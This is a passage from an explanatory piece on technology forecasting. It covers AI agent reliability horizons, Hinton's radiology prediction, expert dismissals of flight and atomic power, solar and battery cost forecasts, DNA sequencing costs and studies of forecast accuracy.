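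The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities, so its early miles are weaker evidence about the cars it runs now.

### AI agents at 50 and 80 percent reliability

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, and like a self-driving car, it can fail at any step. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR usually quotes the 50 percent horizon because it is the easiest to estimate, but many jobs require a much higher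 success rate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one horizon into another. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time that a task contains. If its 50 percent horizon is *T*₅₀, it completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀), so a task twice as long as the horizon has a 25 percent chance of success. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is then

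*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

By this calculation, the horizon at 80 percent reliability is 0.322 of the 50 percent horizon. At 99 percent it is about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides it by ten. If horizons double every seven months, as METR first estimated, each additional nine takes about two years, similar to the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla.

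Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, fell well short of this prediction. On METR's original set of tasks, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes, or 0.09 times as long, at 80 percent. The table compares METR's estimates with Ord's model and with a model in which the failure rate falls as the task goes on.

| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | METR's estimate |
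|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 13 min | – |
| 99% | 4 min | 15 seconds | – |

A *Weibull* model can describe a falling failure rate by raising the constant-rate ratio to the power 1/*k*. The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls over time when *k* is below 1. Ord abandoned the constant-rate assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton put *k* below 1 for every model, typically at about 0.6. Even that does not fully account for Opus 4.5's results, which Ord said were puzzling. Noise may be part of the explanation, since METR's 95 percent range for the 50 percent horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty. METR also noted that Opus 4.5 did unusually well on the longer tasks, which lengthens the 50 percent horizon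 without improving reliability on short ones.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a gap in other models too, with 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. So a horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean someone can hand an agent half a day's work and rely on the result.

The gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is much weaker evidence about how agents fail. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within every task, but half the tasks are easy, with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours, and half are hard, with one of 30 minutes. For the whole set, the 50 percent horizon is about 97 minutes and the 80 percent horizon about 20, a ratio of 0.21. The failure rate appears to fall only because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026)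 proves a general version of this result and shows that repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish a falling failure rate from a mix of easy and hard tasks. In METR's first set of data, the repeated runs are evidence against a falling rate for five leading models, but only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

Very high reliability is even harder to judge. Ord notes that the Weibull model gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data cannot settle which is right. This is because confirming such high reliability takes many trials. By the RAND formula, a tester needs 299 independent runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99 percent of the time on tasks of one kind, and 2,995 runs to show the same for 99.9 percent. METR's original set had 170 tasks of widely varying lengths.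 *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, a 2026 analysis of mathematical puzzles, adds that horizons depend on the chosen tasks and human baseline, so they are not fixed properties of a model.

AI agents may not take as long as self-driving cars to come into wide use. A programmer can test an agent's code, throw it away and ask for another attempt, but the harm from a car hitting someone can't be undone. Where people can check the work quickly, an agent that fails one time in five may still save them time. The comparison with cars fits better where errors are serious or hard to spot.

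### Radiologists

Medical imaging is one of the fields where errors have serious consequences. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Radiologists are still in demand. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, roughly 48 percent more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, even though it was using hundreds of AI models.

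The software did become useful. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found at least as many cancers as the usual reading by two radiologists and cut the reading work by 44 percent. But most products detect one kind of abnormality in one kind of scan, and many perform worse in a new hospital than in the tests their makers published. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues. When software makes scans quicker to read, doctors can order more of them.

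Hinton's forecast was clearly wrong about employment, but it is only a partial example of capable AI failing to displace workers, because no system has yet matched a radiologist across the whole job. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

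## Experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it worked

Experts have also made the opposite mistake, calling a technology impossible or distant a few years before someone built it. People who expect transformative AI soon cite these cases when specialists tell them it is decades away. The best-known versions of this argument come from the science fiction author Arthur C. Clarke and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Clarke asked why competent scientists so often misjudged what was possible, and Yudkowsky applied the lesson to AI.

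### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962) has two chapters on the "hazards of prophecy". A *failure of nerve* occurs when an expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. A *failure of imagination* occurs when an expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

One of Clarke's examples of the first failure is the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel fighting gravity near the Earth. Such assumptions matter enormously because a rocket has to lift its own fuel.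 In the simplest case, its starting weight divided by its final weight is

*e*^(Δ*v*/*v*ₑ)

where Δ*v* is the total change of speed that the trip requires and *v*ₑ is the speed of the exhaust. One ton per pound corresponds to an exponent of about 7.6, and a million tons per pound to about 21.4. Campbell could therefore be wrong by a factor of a million just by making the trip look 2.8 times as demanding as it was. Robert Goddard had published a much better analysis years earlier, which Campbell evidently had not consulted.

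Clarke's example of the second failure was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars were made of. Within decades, astronomers were using the spectroscope to identify chemical elements in stars from their light. Clarke faulted Comte for ruling out anything like the spectroscope, not for failing to foresee it.

Clarke's First Law, which he based on such cases, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and "very probably wrong" when he calls it impossible. The law gives no dates, so a technology could take a century to arrive without contradicting it. Clarke also claimed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. That claim is untestable, because anyone can explain a failure by saying that people did not want it enough.

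### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no event will make everyone agree that AGI is close before it arrives. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reacted, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He argued that signs of AI progress are more like the smoke, because people can always disagree about what the signs mean.

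He claims that important technologies have often looked decades away, even to leading scientists, five years before they appeared. In his view, experts who can't see how to do something will say "fifty years" whether the real wait is fifty years or two, because not knowing how feels the same in both cases. He does not claim that a forecast of fifty years is a sign that success is near. The arrival date also depends on what the leading team knows, which is more than most experts know. Experts also tend to judge the remaining work by how hard it is with their present tools.

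Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. He took this as a sign that their confident long-range forecasts did not come from any model of progress. If he is right, confident forecasts that AGI is close are also suspect. He accepted that people can rarely predict when a technology will arrive more than a year or two ahead.

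### What the critics of flight denied

The intervals in the best-documented cases range from weeks to nine years.

| Who and when | What they denied | What happened | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Newcomb, September 1901 | A flying machine could carry a person without a new metal or force | The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903 | 2 years 3 months |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | People would fly within fifty years | The same flight | about 2 years |
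| New York Times, 9 October 1903 | Engineers would build a working machine in under a million years | The same flight | 69 days |
| Ernest Rutherford, 11 September 1933 | Splitting atoms by bombardment could be a source of power | The first reactor ran on 2 December 1942 | 9 years 3 months |
| Enrico Fermi, 1939 | Uranium could probably sustain a chain reaction | The same reactor | 3 to 4 years |

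In *Is the Airship Coming?*, an article for McClure's Magazine, Newcomb, one of America's leading astronomers, based his case against flying machines on a law of scale. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to support twice as much weight. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

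The law is correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed. A machine twice as large can stay up by flying about 41 percent faster if its engine delivers roughly 11 times the power for eight times the weight. That requires a better engine, but not a new force of nature. Newcomb wrote about steam and electric power, whereas the Wrights built a light petrol engine. He also thought that any engine failure would be fatal. On 21 October 1903, the day before he published a second article on the subject, the Wrights were making glides of up to 70 seconds without an engine.

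Newcomb's most quoted sentence says that "no possible combination" of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances. Clarke dated it to about the time of the Wrights' first flight, but Todayinsci, an online collection of science quotations, traces it to Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), which came out after the flight. Its claim about long distances was still wrong. In August 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American reminded readers of Newcomb's opinion in *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*. In 1903 Newcomb had thought that people would quite likely fly between continents in the 20th century, but only after a great scientific discovery, perhaps of how to control gravity.

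A flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, crashed on its first trial. In response, the New York Times's *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* joked that if birds took thousands of years to evolve wings, mathematicians and mechanics might build a working flying machine in one to ten million years, assuming they could also overcome the limits of their materials. After Langley's second failure, the paper advised him to stop wasting his time and money, as Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts. The Wrights flew a week later. The articles were a journalist's mockery more than an expert forecast, and the paper was right that Langley's project was failing.

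Wilbur Wright's remark is better evidence for Yudkowsky, because few people knew more about flight. Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years", according to Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. He had believed since at least 1900 that flight was possible, so he was wrong only about the date. He added that he had avoided all predictions ever since, but in a January 1908 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Twelve days later Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, although French builders already knew something of the Wrights' gliders. The letter also records that two years earlier three aviation pioneers working in France had predicted, too optimistically, that someone there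 would surpass the Wrights within three months.

*They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of how Americans received the news that the Wrights had flown, attributes the public's disbelief partly to scientists such as Newcomb. People saw no reason to trust two bicycle mechanics over a famous astronomer who had explained why flight could not work.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a British scientific meeting in 1933 that anyone looking for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and agreed that a single reaction could release far more energy than the proton carried, but said that "on the average" nobody could expect to gain energy that way. The Times of London reported these remarks, and Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces them.

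He was right about that method. In the experiments of his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, a proton that split a lithium nucleus released roughly 70 times its own energy, but only about one proton in a billion did so, so they put in more than ten million times as much energy as they got out. Shorter reports of the speech left out his qualification. Two days after it, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), published in New Zealand, said only that experiments had proved the hope of atomic energy to be moonshine.

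Clarke called this a failure of imagination and said that Rutherford had not considered a reaction that released more energy than it took to start. The Times report shows that Rutherford had considered this, but he left self-sustaining reactions out of his argument. The historian John Jenkin suggests that Rutherford suspected neutrons might make atomic energy possible, and played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. If so, the remark was not an honest forecast, but evidence of a private motive is hard to find.

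The physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read about the speech and was annoyed. Richard Rhodes tells the story in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Later that year, waiting at a traffic light, Szilard realised that neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. If an atom absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could split two more atoms, whose neutrons could split four more. Eighty doublings would split about half a kilogram of uranium. But Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, and chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium only at the end of 1938.

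Yudkowsky reports that Fermi was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he supervised one in Chicago. Szilard recalled that Fermi called it a remote possibility and put the chance at ten percent. Events with a ten percent chance do happen, and Fermi took this one seriously enough to work on it. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi later said that usable fission power was fifty years off, but says he did not keep the source. Fermi's first reactor produced almost no power. Engineers first generated electricity from fission in 1951, 18 years after Rutherford's speech.

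### Quotations without a source

Several famous dismissals are poorly documented. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but no contemporary record of the remark is known. It may be a garbled version of what his son told shareholders in 1953, that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine and received 18. Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, is said to have declared in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been, but there is no good source for this either. The physicist Lord Kelvin is also quoted, without a good source, as saying that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but he did write in an 1896 letter that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any flight except ballooning.

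### Why experts miss what is coming

Clarke and Yudkowsky give much the same explanation, which is that experts estimate how far the methods they know could go, but the missing piece is often a method they don't know. Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised the Wrights, said in his introduction to the lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901) that engineers who looked into flight soon decided that the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. The Wrights concentrated on balance and steering, which almost every earlier experimenter had failed to master, while car makers were improving the petrol engine. In Rutherford's case, the missing piece was a reaction that nobody had yet discovered.

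This explains some of the errors better than others. Campbell overlooked work that was already published, while Wilbur Wright lost hope of finding the missing pieces and soon afterward found them himself.

Undiscovered facts can also be obstacles. Fusion researchers in the 1950s did not know how quickly a hot plasma would escape from their machines, and geneticists in 2000 did not know how many genes contribute to a common disease. Both facts made the task harder. An expert who allows for undiscovered facts should therefore widen the range of possible dates in both directions, because the possibility of such facts is not in itself a reason to expect the technology sooner.

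### How often dismissals are right

An expert can also make a reasonable forecast and still look foolish. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, one LessWrong reader imagines rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the final roll. If a technology has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, the average wait is fifty years, but the chance that it arrives within two years is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent. Out of every hundred technologies that well-calibrated experts called fifty years away, about four would work within two years. Wilbur Wright's forecast could have been one of these cases.

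The weight a dismissal deserves also depends on how often experts dismiss technologies that do not arrive. Suppose that 5 out of 100 proposed technologies will work within five years, and that experts dismiss four of those five and 90 of the other 95. Then 4 of the 94 dismissed technologies will work, or 4.3 percent. That is barely below the 5 percent for the whole group, so a forecaster learns almost nothing from a dismissal, even though 96 percent of the dismissals are correct. If the experts dismissed the same 90 failures but only one of the five successes, 1 in 91 dismissed technologies would work, or 1.1 percent, and a dismissal would be strong evidence. A list of famous mistakes includes some of the wrongly dismissed successes and none of the correctly dismissed failures, so forecasters cannot calculate these proportions from it.

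Neither Clarke nor Yudkowsky counted the cases in which experts dismissed a technology and were right. *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, claims that educated opinion "almost always massively underestimates" what will be feasible. Its author bases this on an impression from reading history and says that a systematic survey would be useful. He or she also thought that futurists judged feasibility better but were often too optimistic about dates.

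Correct dismissals are easy to find but seldom famous. In the article in which he doubted the aeroplane, Newcomb rightly defended scientists who had been ridiculed for rejecting a plan, funded by Congress, to make rain in Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky. He also correctly doubted that steerable balloons would become an ordinary way to carry passengers and freight. Of his three dismissals, only the one about aeroplanes is still well known. He also rightly warned that past wonders do not prove that everything is possible.

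Some dismissals were wrong about what was possible but right about the near future. In 1842 the British Astronomer Royal, George Airy, reportedly called Charles Babbage's design for a programmable mechanical computer worthless. Clarke points out that the principles were good, but Babbage never finished the machine. Automatic computing became important only with the electronics of the 1940s, so someone who had bet on Babbage because experts are often wrong would have waited a century.

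An expert's reason for dismissing a technology is a better guide to whether it will work than the expert's reputation. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can square the circle with a ruler and compass, and a perpetual motion machine would violate well-tested physics. "Nobody knows how to do it yet" is a much weaker reason, and it is the usual basis for saying that AGI is far away. It does not justify confidence in a distant date, nor does it make an early one likely.

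## Cost declines that beat official forecasts

Energy forecasts are better evidence than famous dismissals, which don't reveal how often experts are too cautious. Agencies and research groups publish these forecasts regularly, with numbers that anyone can later compare with the outcome. For about two decades, most of these forecasts underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper and how much people would install. People who think technologies tend to beat forecasts rely heavily on this record, and on the falling costs of batteries and DNA sequencing.

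### The experience curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who was not related to the brothers, reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant fraction each time the total number built doubled. The same pattern in other products is called an *experience curve*, or Wright's law:

*C*(*X*) = *C*₁ × *X*^(−*b*)

Here *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *X* is cumulative output, and *b* sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−*b*), so the fraction saved, called the *learning rate*, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). At a learning rate of 20 percent, *b* is about 0.32, and ten doublings leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of the starting cost. But ten doublings multiply cumulative output by 1,024, and the last doubling requires making as many units as had ever been made before it. Costs therefore keep falling quickly only while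 cumulative output keeps growing quickly.

*Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives a learning rate for silicon solar panels of 25 percent over 40 years and 32 percent from 2006 to 2020.

Forecasters also use a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year whatever the output. It is hard to tell apart from Wright's law while output grows exponentially. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) reports that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by 44 percent a year for 30 years. If cumulative output grows that fast and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 11 percent a year. When output growth slows, the forecast decline in cost slows under Wright's law but not under Moore's. The paper adds that experience does not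 itself make a product cheaper, but rises along with research and other efforts that do.

### Solar power in the agency's outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes an annual World Energy Outlook. In 2009, when the world had about 23 GW of solar capacity, the outlook's main scenario projected 244 GW in 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, 14 years early (a signed error of −14 years). Even Greenpeace, which was campaigning for solar power, expected only 921 GW by 2030. Capacity had reached about 2,800 GW by the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

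| IEA report | Expected solar capacity | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 outlook | 244 GW in total by 2030 | Passed in 2016 |
| 2019 renewables forecast | About 700 GW added in 2019–2024 | About 1,700 GW |
| 2025 outlook | An average of 540 GW added each year to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2026 renewables forecast | About 3,600 GW added in 2026–2031 | Not yet known |

The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025, about 12 percent more than in 2024 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026). The November 2025 outlook had included a scenario in which annual additions stalled at around the 2024 level, pv magazine reported.

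In its latest forecast, from November 2026, the IEA expects about 3,600 GW of new solar capacity over six years, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). That is about 600 GW a year, so the agency again expects annual additions to stay at roughly their current level. If they kept growing by 12 percent a year, the total would be about 5,500 GW. The agency may be right this time, because growth has already slowed and China, which accounted for over 60 percent of the world's new renewable capacity in 2025, is changing its support for renewables, as WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) notes.

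The cost of solar power fell much faster in the 2010s than climate researchers projected. These researchers use *integrated assessment models*, which simulate the economy and the energy system together, to advise governments on how to cut emissions. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. The actual fall was 15 percent a year. Over ten years, that reduced the cost by 80 percent, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate, so solar power ended the decade at about a quarter of the average projected cost. The teams reported their projections in 2014, when they could already have known how costs had moved in the first few years.

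### Why the projections were too low

Many of these models included an experience curve, but the modellers restricted it. In a model that always chooses the cheapest energy, Wright's law can create a loop in which lower costs lead to more installations, which lower costs further. To stop solar power from taking over implausibly fast, the modellers limited how quickly it could grow and set *floor costs* below which its cost could not fall. Actual solar costs later fell below several of these floors. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for floor costs, and point out that such limits always make projections more pessimistic.

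The IEA erred for a different reason. Its main scenario depends on government policy, and Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* describes the present version as representing "the prevailing direction of travel for the energy system". Governments kept adding support. German subsidies created a large market in the 2000s, Chinese manufacturers built bigger factories to supply it, and the lower prices attracted buyers in countries that had offered little help. A scenario that mostly holds policy constant leaves out much of this process.

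Experts may also avoid forecasts that sound absurd. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that anyone who predicts costs will fall 80 percent in ten years risks being laughed at, although solar costs had fallen by that much.

The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) replies that the agency's outlook presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". This is a fair answer to critics who treat the outlook as a prediction. If a scenario assumes unchanged policy and governments then change it, the outcome does not refute the scenario. But the reply does not cover all of the agency's errors. Way and colleagues found that its projected solar costs were too high even in scenarios with the most ambitious climate policies and the fastest innovation. The agency does call its renewables reports forecasts, and the 2019 report expected less than half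 of the solar capacity that was later installed.

### Batteries and wind

The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $110 in 2025. Way and colleagues found that the major energy models had overestimated the cost of batteries and underestimated their use, as they had for solar. About 110 GW of battery storage came into service in 2025, more than the gas-fired capacity added in any single year, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies that find many solar and battery projections are still too pessimistic.

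Wind power is a more mixed case. Experts surveyed in 2020 predicted future costs 50 percent lower than those predicted in a similar 2015 survey, according to Beiter, Wiser and colleagues in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*. Costs had fallen much faster between the surveys than the earlier group expected. Some planners then relied on further declines. Offshore wind developers in Britain and the United States cancelled projects, and governments failed to attract bids. The Clean Air Task Force (CATF 2023) blames this on rigid adherence to particular forecasts and recommends that planners allow for costs that stop falling or rise.

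### Testing cost forecasts on past data

A *hindcast* tests a forecasting method by making a forecast from only the data available at a past date, then comparing it with what happened. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to test six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law performed best, with Moore's law close behind.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to know how far such forecasts can be trusted. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Then they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead,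 the average squared error is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate over time, and the second from misjudging the trend. With *m* at 5, the squared error is 25 times as large at ten years as at one year, so a typical error is five times as large. More historical data reduces only the second term.

The actual errors were larger than this version predicts, partly because one unusually good year tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this effect and chose its strength to fit the errors. The model then matched the errors well.

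They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer ranges, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though fewer technologies had enough data for the test. This complicates the case that forecasters are too cautious, because people who extended past trends were not generally too pessimistic about costs. The solar modellers were too pessimistic because they expected much slower progress than the roughly 10 percent a year by which module prices had been falling since 1980.

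Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar prices. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and continuing the trend gives about $0.15 in 2030, in 2013 dollars. They gave about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. By 2025 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly $0.10 per watt, already below the central forecast for 2030. But that price probably does not reflect the cost of making them. Over 90 percent of major Chinese solar manufacturers reported losses in 2026 because of overcapacity and price wars, according to Business Today's *India saved $100 billion on fossil fuel imports in last 15 years*.

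Statistical models have also been more accurate than experts, at least for energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts of 2019 costs, made up to ten years earlier, with the actual costs. The forecasts came from structured surveys of experts and from four statistical models based on either time or output. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, both the experts' and the models' central forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies.

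Six technologies are too few to establish a general bias. If each central forecast were as likely to be too high as too low, at least five out of six would still be too high about 11 percent of the time. These technologies also benefited from many of the same climate policies, so they are not six independent tests. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market changes explain the fast progress, and they do not assume it will continue. Farmer and Lafond's larger sample is better evidence about technologies in general, although 39 of its 53 were industrial chemicals or metals.

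Way and colleagues rely on hindcasts of 50 technologies. These included about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were close to the size the method predicts. Farmer worked on these tests too, so they do not independently confirm his earlier results. When Way and colleagues applied the method to solar, wind and batteries, most of the later costs fell within its 95 percent ranges, but they gave the model the actual output for the later years. This is a good test of whether an experience curve can turn output into cost, but a forecaster in 2010 would also have had to predict the output, which the IEA got wrong.

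Tests of this kind are still rare. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 327 articles that extrapolated technological trends. Only 25 met their standards, which included checking the forecasts against data the forecaster had not used.

### DNA sequencing and Moore's law

From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome at the centres it funded. It plotted the results alongside a line for Moore's law, under which the cost would halve every two years.

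| Date | Cost per genome | Moore's law line |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | $11.6 million |
| October 2008 | $340,000 | $8.2 million |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | $720,000 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $74,000 |

Until late 2007 the cost fell only a little faster than the line. It fell by 95 percent over the next twelve months because the centres had switched to a different method. The older machines used Frederick Sanger's technique to separate DNA fragments in thin tubes, and could read only about a hundred at a time. The new ones fixed millions of fragments to a surface and photographed them all as chemical reactions revealed one letter after another.

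Extrapolation fails badly around a break like this. Extending the 2001–2007 trend would have produced a cost forecast of about $240,000 for October 2015, nearly 200 times too high, while extending the trend of 2007–2011, when the cost fell to about $7,700, would have produced one of roughly $8, about 150 times too low. Farmer and Lafond found a milder version of this problem across their whole sample, where technologies that improved faster were less predictable.

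Sequencing costs fell faster than Moore's law, but Moore's law describes computer chips and was not a forecast for sequencing. In 2004 the institute set its own targets of a $100,000 genome in five years and a $1,000 genome in ten. The centres met the first target on time, in 2009. The sequencing company Illumina claimed to have met the second in 2014, but the institute's figures did not drop below $1,000 until about 2019, five years late.

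### Cheap components and missing technologies

A low price for one component does not make a technology important. Solar cells were first used practically in 1958, to power an American satellite. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, yet solar panels supplied only a little over 8 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to pv magazine. The rest of a solar installation has fallen in price more slowly than the panels, and owners also need grid connections and a source of power at night. Cheap DNA sequencing has likewise changed laboratories much more than ordinary medical care.

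The evidence also comes mostly from technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond chose their series mainly because the data were available, then dropped 13 technologies that were not clearly improving, including nuclear power. This was reasonable for studying how improvement continues, but their results cannot show how often a new technology starts to improve. Way and colleagues say that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Carbon capture, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

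Experience curves are also least reliable for new technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* explains that there is often too little output to estimate a learning rate. *The structure of technological learning* finds that two analysts who agree on the rate can still get very different projections, depending on whether they assume that experience with one design or in one country lowers costs elsewhere. Forecasters do not even have the cost of a first unit for a fusion power plant or AGI, so they cannot use an experience curve to predict when either will arrive.

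## What systematic studies of forecast error find

Fusion is taking longer than forecast and solar power came sooner, but individual cases like these don't show which way forecasts err in general. Some researchers have therefore collected hundreds of forecasts on many subjects and measured their errors against what happened. Two such studies are the main support for the third view of the record, that timing errors have no general direction.

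### Two large counts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues drew on about 300 technology forecasts they had analysed for the US Defense Department. They found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

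In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, then studied forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy paid for the work and chose 17 documents, including *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA technology forecasts and several UN projections. One document contained no forecasts of its own. From the other 16, Mullins took 761 forecasts specific enough to check and established the outcomes of 435. Only 128 of these concerned technology. The others were about population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment.

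Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast interval on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has an interval of ten years, so any year from 1997 to 2003 would count. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside the range. By this rule, 35 percent of all the forecasts succeeded, as did 37 percent of those about technology.

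The rule favours distant forecasts because it gives a 30-year forecast a window of 19 years and a ten-year forecast a window of seven. Success rates were 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that, and Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the same success rate is easier to achieve with a wider window.

Before calculating the average errors, Mullins removed 12 forecasts that had missed by more than 23 years. The table covers the rest, except those from two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

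| Method | Forecasts | Success rate | Events that happened | Mean signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 52 | +0.6 |
| Extending trends by judgement | 36 | 42% | 25 | −0.4 |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 63 | −1.4 |
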